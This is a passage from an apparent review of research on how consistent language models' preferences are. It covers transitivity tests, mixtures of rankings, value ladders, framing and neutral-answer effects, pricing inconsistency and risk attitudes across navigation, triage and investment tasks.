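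Chawla and colleagues say their test rules out several models, including the Thurstone model used by Mazeika and colleagues. But the test assumes that every option is equally noisy, whereas that version of the Thurstone model gives each option its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If A and B each have a variance of 0.5 and C has a variance of 8.5, the chooser picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 75%. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for A over C, so this chooser fails the test even though it has a single ranking. Some of the shortfalls may therefore come from options on which a model's choices are unusually noisy. Unequal noise cannot explain circles such as GPT-OSS's, because the option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time.

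### Several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each of which is consistent. Such a mixture can go in a circle, as voting theorists have known for centuries. Suppose a chooser uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
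| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| All three, equally often | A (67%) | B (67%) | C (67%) |

The researchers suggest that language models might acquire several rankings because they learn from the writing of millions of people and from the feedback of many annotators, who disagree with one another.

In their statistical model, a chooser draws a ranking at random for each comparison, with probability π(k) for ranking k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's utilities:

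P(x over y) = Σ π(k) · [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(u(k,x) − u(k,y))))]

The coin toss allows for models that say they can't decide and pick at random.

To summarise how many rankings matter, the researchers calculate an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ π(k) · ln π(k))

Three equally common rankings give exactly 3, and a single ranking gives 1. Human answers to the Moral Machine give about 2.6, because the rankings have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common of the three protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The results for the language models were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure converged poorly:

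| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

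These numbers are better read as "one ranking" or "more than one" than as exact counts. The four fits marked with an asterisk are unreliable. The procedure also allowed at most five rankings, so values close to 5 may reflect that limit. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

Having more than one ranking also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has more than one set of values, since several models needed a mixture of rankings even for questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its most common one. The model seems to have been confused about Denver's size.

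Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the model's choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. They did not compare it with a Thurstone model that lets noise differ between options, which would have been a harder comparison. They acknowledge an alternative explanation, that noise may be correlated across items.

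Something other than a mixture must also cause some of the inconsistency. OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking for half-lives, yet its typical excess shortfall there, with wording and order fixed, was nearly 8 points, among the largest in the study.

### Ranking moral principles

Researchers can test whether any mixture of rankings could account for a model's choices. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. So if 90% of the rankings in a mixture put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% do both, and a model choosing by that mixture must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

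Under a more lenient requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A need only beat C at least half the time. If a model's choices meet this requirement, the options can be ranked in an order that predicts every majority choice. The table gives the lowest percentage for A over C that each requirement permits.

| A over B | B over C | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings | Strong transitivity |
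|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The mixture requirement is easy to meet when a model's choices are split nearly evenly, and gets harder as they become more lopsided. A mixture of rankings can produce a circle of three options in which each option beats the next 67% of the time, but not one in which each does so 90% of the time.

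In an early study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. They tested the choices against the weak and mixture requirements and found only 11 clear violations, all in models tuned for conversation.

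Results were more mixed for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or sanctity, and the models had to say which violation was worse. The researchers used six groups of stories, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities from the first token.

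Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted one ranking in the weak sense. Only eight still did when the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. DeepSeek's choices fitted one ranking in nine of its 12 sets, but it never followed that ranking decisively.

The low score for mixtures seems to conflict with the findings of Chawla and colleagues. The two studies used different models and stories, but a simpler explanation is that they used different tests. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ranking does, which it can do and still be wrong. Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choice probabilities satisfy the mixture's constraints. A tendency to choose the option in a particular position could also violate those constraints, since each set was shown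 in only one order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set.

An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

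| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Resulting ranking | A, C, B | B, A, C | A, B, C |

Averaging can therefore hide inconsistency as well as create it. Someone relying on the averaged ranking would expect a model to treat A as worse than B and B as worse than C, but it doesn't do so in either set.

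A model's ranking can reasonably change between groups of stories, because a mild act of disloyalty and a grave one may deserve different places. But this doesn't justify the 24 sets in which a model had no consistent ranking even for a single group of stories in a single order, or the frequent changes in ranking when only the order of the two stories changed.

### Varying an outcome by degrees

A fitted ranking should also extend to new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by making outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list better or worse in small steps, creating a series they call a ladder for each outcome. One ladder starts with a human feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. The fourth rung is the original outcome, a human who is happy for ten minutes, and on the seventh the person is happier than ever before.

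A language model wrote the ladders, people flagged those that needed revision, and a second language model checked whether the order of the rungs was clear. This left 100 of the 146 ladders. The researchers then compared every rung with the same 30 fixed outcomes. They asked each question 20 times at a temperature of zero, ten times with the two options in each order.

When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that prefers the fifth rung to the fourth should also pick the fifth at least as often as the fourth against any other outcome. The percentage of picks against a fixed outcome should therefore never fall going up the ladder. On average, this held in only 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and a fixed outcome. In an example from the web summary of *Incoherent Values?*,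 GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. It picked happiness less often at the fourth rung than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

The 59.5% is less bad than it sounds, because one small drop at any of a ladder's six steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had a 92% chance of rising or staying level, a model would pass about 61% of the time. A drop also doesn't necessarily make a model's preferences circular. A model that picks the fourth rung over the alligator 95% of the time and the fifth 90% of the time still prefers both to the alligator.

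Some drops may come from the wording. In the happiness ladder, the fourth rung is a single short clause, while its neighbours are longer and more vivid. Longer descriptions raised the value of hotel amenities in the experiment by Reusens and colleagues. If wording caused the drop here, the model's preferences are still unstable, but because of how the rungs are described rather than the amount of happiness.

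The test can also be too lenient. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human is, gets a perfect score because its percentage stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning on, and its average percentage hardly changed from rung to rung.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models do better. With reasoning off, the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.1% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 60.0%. This is evidence against a simple link between size and consistency. It doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' result, which concerns circular preferences among random outcomes, a different and much rarer failure.

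### Does reasoning make choices more consistent?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on four requirements from the theory of choice between gambles, and found that models that reasoned before answering met them more often than models that did not. The first two requirements are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that if A is better than B, a gamble between A and a third prize is better than a gamble between B and that prize at the same odds. A model that reasons before answering can detect that two answers would conflict, or work out a rule and apply it.

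The Llama models that Song and colleagues tested mostly chose transitively between gambles without reasoning, so Tak and colleagues are too sweeping when they conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

The benefit may also depend on whether a formula can answer the question. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. A model that calculates and applies these averages correctly will pass nearly any test of consistency over money gambles, but no comparable calculation exists for choosing between a happy human and a living alligator.

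We can check such questions against Ajayi and colleagues' results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that never fell going up the ladder and the percentage with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
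| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning helped the three GPT-5.4 models a lot, helped two others slightly and hurt GLM-4.5 Hybrid. In all six, clear upward trends became less common. One likely reason is that reasoning made more comparisons completely one-sided, so the rung no longer mattered. If so, part of the improvement came from models ceasing to respond to the ladder rather than ordering its rungs more carefully.

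A model that reasons before it answers can still have more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, had the highest effective number of rankings on the Moral Machine.

### How accurate predictions and inconsistent choices fit together

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on made predictable choices, even though almost a fifth of its comparisons contained a drop. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of its comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one answer in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it did not, the formula gave the first a higher probability 96.1% of the time. Across all 16 model configurations, this figure was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the rungs, so the order of the rungs helps predict what models choose.

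Part of the explanation is that inconsistencies can be systematic and still affect few pairs. Suppose a model ranks 100 options and always picks the higher-ranked of two, except when they are exactly two places apart, when it always picks the lower. The ranking mispredicts 98 of the 4,950 pairs, so it predicts 98% of choices correctly. But every three neighbours in the ranking form a circle, because the model picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If a researcher draws three options at random, the chance of finding a circle is 0.12%, far below the 1% that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models.

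Also, accuracy usually counts only which option the model picks more often. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time fits the ranking A, B, C perfectly by that measure. Its choices still violate strong transitivity, and no mixture of rankings could produce them.

Real inconsistencies can occur among dissimilar options, as DeepSeek-R1's trouble with Denver shows. But where they cluster among similar options, an average over random pairs makes a model look more reliable than it is for the decisions people are likely to delegate. People rarely need help when one option is obviously better. They are more likely to ask about three similar funds, and a model whose choices fit one ranking well overall could still prefer the first fund to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

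## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

A model's answers depend a lot on how the question is put, though the strength of a preference changes more easily than its direction. The order of the options affects the answers, and Buchanan and Foster had to correct for it in their portfolio menus. Reversing a rating scale, offering a "no preference" answer or asking for a price in a different way can shift the answers by more than the differences researchers set out to measure.

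### Rating scales and cultural values

Some researchers give models the same surveys that people in many countries have taken, to see whose values the models share. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results hold when a question's format changes but its meaning doesn't. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. One asks how important religion is in your life and offers four answers. They varied whether the scale started at "very important" or "not at all important", and whether the model replied with a number or with the words.

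On a scale from 0 to 1, either change often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A model's answers might therefore look closer to Japan's or to Nigeria's depending on which end of the scale came first. Randomness probably doesn't explain the shifts, since the temperature was zero and the researchers averaged three runs. The shifts may be larger than reported, because the published formula weights each average by its share of the answers, which halves the difference when the shares are equal.

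Small models may be especially sensitive. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a shift of about 0.20 from reversing the scale in versions of Phi-3-mini, and suggests that the model's small size is one reason.

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task, where a model might reveal them without being asked about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, across six cultural dimensions, and asked the five models to rate them. Asking for a short explanation before the rating clearly changed the results on three of the six dimensions. So did rating the letters separately instead of comparing them, and casting the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. The researchers chose these roles because they should not affect what counts as a good letter. That is debatable, since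 a nervous applicant and a manager may look for different things, but the changes caused by using a scale with four, five or six points are harder to defend.

How well a model appears to represent a culture also depends on the prompt. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimised on examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94.

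### Free text, fixed formats and pairs of tasks

The answer format matters for choices between tasks too. In a small informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked which of two tasks they would rather do. Ten of the twelve tasks came from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text, which another model interpreted, or in a fixed format that forced a choice. A Bradley–Terry fit gave each task a rating, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

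Each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but the sizes of the ratings differed substantially. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks were imprecise. For some tasks, though, the difference between formats was too large to be sampling error. That doesn't necessarily mean a model valued the tasks differently, because a format that makes every choice more decisive spreads all the Bradley–Terry ratings further apart.

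The experiment also tested whether ratings add up, by having the models choose between two sequences of two tasks each in the fixed format. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its tasks' ratings, though far from perfectly. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person might also enjoy one task but prefer a rest to two. Still, adding up Haiku's ratings of short jobs doesn't show what it would choose in a longer one.

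### Permission not to choose

A model that is forced to choose can appear to have a preference even if it would report none when allowed to. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries far more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair drawn from 11 of these countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, its answers again formed a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

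Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the method, which goes a little too far. If GPT-4o had picked at random when forced to choose, the countries' average scores would have been nearly equal. They weren't, so something in the model tilts its forced answers, even if it is only a weak association with a country's name. GPT-4o does not express this tilt when it can answer neutrally, but that doesn't show what it would do if it had to send the only ambulance to one of two people. The test also compared only one life with one life, so it did not check the exchange rates between different numbers of lives.

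In other areas, a neutral option changes much less. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias and found that this rarely moved a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. When models did answer, they favoured the same groups as under forced choice. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different types of source to see which they believed. Every model still ranked the sources transitively when "Can't be answered" was an option, and 11 produced the same ranking as without that option. Most models seldom used it, even though they had too little information to settle the conflict.

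Neutral answers can also be artefacts of how the question is put. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers increased abstentions by 34.5% on questions that models otherwise had to answer. Those questions were not about preferences, but offering "No preference" may have the same effect, since it is an easy answer to an awkward question. GPT-4o's perfect neutrality about human lives could reflect a settled view that lives are equal, or a learned habit of choosing the least controversial answer.

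A researcher can partly tell these apart by checking whether the model also behaves neutrally. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose on behalf of an invented user. In one example, the user needs a phone case in either vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The prompt describes the user as having no consistent colour preference and as either fond of risk or averse to it. A model that respected the user's neutrality could pick tangerine every time or half the time, but its choices should not depend on the user's attitude to risk.

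When the prompt said that the user had no colour preference, changing an unrelated trait often changed the models' choices. Across 477 test cases and five open-weight models, it shifted the choice probabilities by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases. The models could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, so they had not simply missed the instruction. A model's claim to be neutral is therefore weak evidence that its choices are neutral.

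### Neutral answers and the gap between stated and revealed preferences

The choice of permitted answers can also determine whether a model's stated preferences seem to match the choices it makes. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models over 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They elicited stated preferences by asking which of two values should generally take priority, and inferred revealed preferences from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas from an existing collection. In one dilemma, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and must choose between two actions, each of which serves certain values at the expense of others.

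They ranked the stated values by how often each won its comparisons. For the dilemmas, they ranked values by Elo rating, a scoring method borrowed from chess. A value gains points when the model picks an action that serves it and loses points when the model rejects such an action. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

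| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Where neutral answers were allowed, a model could say that both options were equal or that it depends. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings. Models used them between 48.2% and 100% of the time in the stated questions, so in at least about half of the forced answers, the model probably ranked values it would not have ranked if a neutral answer had been allowed.

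Forcing a model to choose when it has no firm view can distort a ranking of its values. Suppose a model compares each value with the 15 others, and has a firm view on five of the comparisons and none on the other ten. Truthfulness wins four of its five firm comparisons and creativity wins one. If neutral answers are allowed and left out of the count, truthfulness has a win rate of 80% and creativity 20%. If the model has to choose every time, and truthfulness happens to win three of its ten near ties while creativity wins seven, truthfulness has 7 wins out of 15 and creativity has 8. Creativity now ranks higher, although the model's firm views haven't changed. Leaving out the near ties gives a ranking based on firm views, which are more likely to show up in the dilemmas too.

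In the dilemmas, the same filter can leave too few decisions to rank the values. A model that answers "it depends" 98% of the time decides only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas, so a handful of cases determines where each of the 16 values ranks. Those cases are also unlikely to be typical, since a model that usually abstains will tend to decide only when one action is clearly better. Versions of Ministral 3 8B were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and the researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing an action.

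A correlation near or below zero doesn't mean that a model acts against its stated values. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. About one such pair in 20 would have a correlation outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Llama's 0.2 under forced choice is well within that range, and its 0.7 is well outside it.

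The rise to 0.7 may not come entirely from the neutral answers. The forced-choice baseline followed an earlier protocol with its own question templates, while Mahajan and colleagues wrote new ones for the version with neutral answers, so the wording may have changed too. The filter also changes what the correlation measures, which is now only the comparisons where the model states a preference rather than all of them.

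Which figure matters most depends on what the model will be allowed to do. If it must act, its forced choices in concrete cases, including the arbitrary ones, most closely match that situation. If it can pass a decision to a person, the share of neutral answers is at least as useful as the ranking, because the person can use it to estimate how often to expect a referral. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the statistical model instead of discarding them.

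### Two ways to ask for a price

Asking for a dollar amount avoids forcing a choice, because a model that is indifferent between two options can give a difference of zero. Dollar answers can still contradict each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a described user. An item question asked for the most the user would pay for one item. A pair question listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

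The two kinds of answer should fit together. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $200 for flight A and $260 for flight B, and the listed prices are $150 and $180. Flight A then leaves the user $50 better off and flight B $80 better off:

($260 − $180) − ($200 − $150) = $80 − $50 = $30

The item answers imply that flight B could become $30 more expensive before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers the pair question with $10, the two methods differ by $20. Both favour flight B, but if its price rose by $20, the item answers would still favour B and the pair answer would favour A.

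The comparison assumes that an item's value to the user doesn't depend on its listed price, and that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy. It doesn't assume anything about how features such as legroom and travel time combine to determine an item's value.

Ford and colleagues ran two local tests, each comparing two estimates of the same difference. One is the test just described. The other uses only pair questions, and compares the direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that link them through a third. Suppose that, after prices, flight C is worth $12 more to the user than flight A, and flight B is worth $9 more than flight C. Then B should be worth $21 more than A, so a direct answer of $10 differs from the indirect estimate by $11.

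The joint test finds the values that best fit all of a model's answers about one set of items. In the first example, the three answers are $200, $260 and $10. The best fit values flight A at $206.67 and flight B at $253.33, which implies an answer of $16.67 to the pair question and misses each of the three answers by $6.67. The size of the typical miss (strictly, the square root of the average squared miss) measures the inconsistency. It is smaller than the $20 gap because the fit spreads the disagreement over all three answers.

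Noise alone would produce some misses, so the researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They also simulated a chooser with a single set of values and answers as noisy as the model's, and checked how often it did as badly as the model.

| Model | Typical miss, flights | Typical miss, apartments | Typical miss, hotels | Item and pair answers disagree | They favour opposite offers | Direct answer and route disagree |
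|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

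The first three columns give the typical miss as a share of the average listed price. In dollars, the typical miss was $8 to $18 for flights, $38 to $142 for a month's rent, and $104 to $247 for a night in a hotel. The other columns give the share of comparisons in which the disagreement was too large to be noise.

The joint test used nine combinations of items and user descriptions. Five models failed on all nine and Qwen failed on four, but that doesn't necessarily make Qwen the most consistent. For one description of an apartment hunter, Qwen passed with a typical miss of $67, while Claude failed with a typical miss of $28. Qwen's answers to a repeated question must have varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. Choosing a model by counting failed tests would therefore favor models with more variable answers.

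The hotel results look much worse than the rest, but the design explains at least some of the difference. There were only three hotel rooms, which differed in star rating and appeared at prices from $100 to $1,000. Three values had to account for 23 answers, whereas the flights had 19 values to account for 38. Ford and colleagues caution that the three domains are not a controlled comparison.

Longer routes usually widened the gap. In a separate check with four simple routes, such as a flight getting gradually shorter, the average gap for GPT-OSS rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. Llama's rose from 0.5% to 10.5%. This may be because a model gives a round number for any small improvement. If its answer is $10 for each of sixteen small reductions in flight time, the steps add up to $160, even if its answer for the whole reduction would be $60.

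### Judging for someone else

The models in this audit were estimating what somebody else would pay. One user description includes the line "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." The results therefore show that a model's estimates of a user's values contradict each other, but the model's own preferences could still be stable when nobody has told it whom to choose for.

The vague descriptions only partly excuse the inconsistent answers. Saying that a user wants a low fare doesn't establish whether that user values a shorter flight at $20 or $80. But given the assumptions about money, any one such user's answers would be consistent with each other, so a model's answers could be wrong about the user and still be consistent. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't say which of the two questions elicits answers closer to what a real user wants.

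Estimates of this kind often matter most to people who delegate choices, but they can also bring in considerations the user never mentioned. Ren and colleagues had models choose between investment funds for users who either liked or disliked risk and had no colour preference. Adding an irrelevant colour label to each fund's brochure changed the measured effect of the user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points, although the funds' returns were the same. The models seem to have associated vivid colours with risk.

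More information about the user does not always bring the estimates closer together. When Reusens and colleagues described a student on a tight budget, Llama 3.3 70B's implied value for a harbour view was −HK$22. Adding three past choices in which the student took the cheaper room raised it to HK$582. Neither figure deserves much trust, since with the description alone Llama chose the cheapest room in more than 95% of cases, which leaves very little evidence for estimating the value of the view. A travel company that relied on these figures would conclude that the student valued views more after booking three cheap rooms.

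### People are inconsistent too

Ford and colleagues accept that people also give different answers when a question is put differently. The effects of framing on what people say they would pay are well documented. They argue that a designer should ask whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, but their audit can't settle that without human answers to the same questions.

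The comparison with people roughly holds. People also judge options differently when they see them side by side than when they see them one at a time, which is why Khan and colleagues tried both with the cover letters. People's circular choices also occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, so it would be unfair to count them against models alone.

Models often differ from people in which changes of wording affect their answers, and in which direction. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) gave nine models survey questions with changes of wording that are known to affect people. The models generally didn't react as people do. Even those that shifted in the human direction also reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, an effect that surveys put at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language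 Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency with more than 37,000 variations of questions, but in English they leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Researchers therefore can't simply use corrections designed for human surveys, and may need a separate correction for each model.

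The effects may also differ in size between people and models. Survey research cited in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* finds that the order of the answers usually has a modest effect on people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that order and labels governed the models' answers, with a pull towards whichever answer was labelled A. When the order was randomised, the answers came close to random picks. Those models are several generations old, and the later results on transitive rankings of sources show that newer ones do not pick at random. Comparisons of effect size are also rarely like for like, because a human survey averages over thousands of people, most of whom may not have changed their answer at all, whereas a test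 of one model is closer to asking a single person repeatedly.

Even a model exactly as inconsistent as a person would pose a different problem, because people's quirks differ and partly cancel out across a population. If one model chooses for a million users, a quirk in how it processes a list of options pushes all their choices the same way.

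## Which domains give the most and the least consistent answers?

Some of the inconsistencies described so far came from questions about money. Models gave Ford and colleagues contradictory prices for flights and hotel rooms, and the price they implied for a harbour view changed when Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms. Models may be least consistent about finance, but that is only a hypothesis until someone puts the same kind of question to the same models in several domains.

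Figures from separate studies can't show which domains give the most and least consistent answers, because the studies measure consistency differently. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a budget test with risky assets. In a 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 made its usual investment decision 83% of the time at a given level of perceived risk. These results don't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5 is more consistent, because a budget score depends on how much money the contradictions waste. A model that often contradicts itself over small sums can still score close to 1, whereas every departure from the usual decision counts in full toward the 83% figure.

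### Navigation, triage and investment

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of domains. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks with the same structure. In each task, the participant rates the situation's risk from 0 to 100 and makes a decision, which the researchers place on a five-point scale from most cautious to boldest.

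- **Navigation:** The model flies a drone across a grid with walls, a limited battery and a wind it can't observe directly. Afterwards it rates how dangerous the environment was. Moving up or down while the wind is blowing counts as cautious, and moving forward counts as bold.
- **Triage:** The model follows a simulated patient through 9 to 12 updates of vital signs, rates the patient's risk and assigns one of five levels of urgency. A more urgent level counts as more cautious.
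- **Investment:** The model sees 60 past price movements for each of three assets, rates the risk in the market and divides a portfolio between them. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

To measure consistency, Sun and colleagues ran three conditions of each task 30 times, clearing the model's memory between trials. They grouped the trials by reported risk and found the most common decision in each group. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model made that decision.

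| Model | Navigation | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89 | 91 | 83 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 100 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 78 | 66 | 97 |
| Average | 93.3 | 91.7 | 88.7 |

Investment had the lowest average consistency, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was the least consistent task for only three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek. Triage was the least consistent for Qwen and Grok, and navigation was the least consistent for Claude, by a single point. Grok was far more consistent in investment than in either of the other tasks.

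The order of the averages also depends on which models are included. Without Gemini, triage comes last at 90.0%, behind investment at 92.4% and navigation at 93.2%. Without Grok, investment falls to 87.0%, more than nine points behind the other two. With all six models, the gap between navigation and investment averages 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.9, so another six models could easily reverse it.

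Some of the gap may come from how the researchers coded the decisions. Triage already has five levels, but for the other two tasks, an algorithm sorted everyone's decisions into five groups. If two adjacent boundaries between groups fell at 30% and 50% in the volatile asset, a model that alternated between 29% and 31% would look inconsistent, while one that varied between 32% and 48% would look perfectly consistent.

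It may also be easier for a model to look consistent in triage, because the risk rating and the decision are nearly the same judgment. A patient risk rating of 95 almost determines the level of urgency, while a market risk rating of 60 doesn't imply any particular portfolio.

### Beliefs vary most in navigation

The ranking changes for beliefs, where consistency means reporting the same level of risk each time. Sun and colleagues measured how much a model's risk ratings varied when it faced the same environment repeatedly, as a percentage of its average rating. Navigation had the most consistent decisions, but its ratings varied the most, by an average of 15.9% across the six models, compared with 6.2% in investment and 4.8% in triage.

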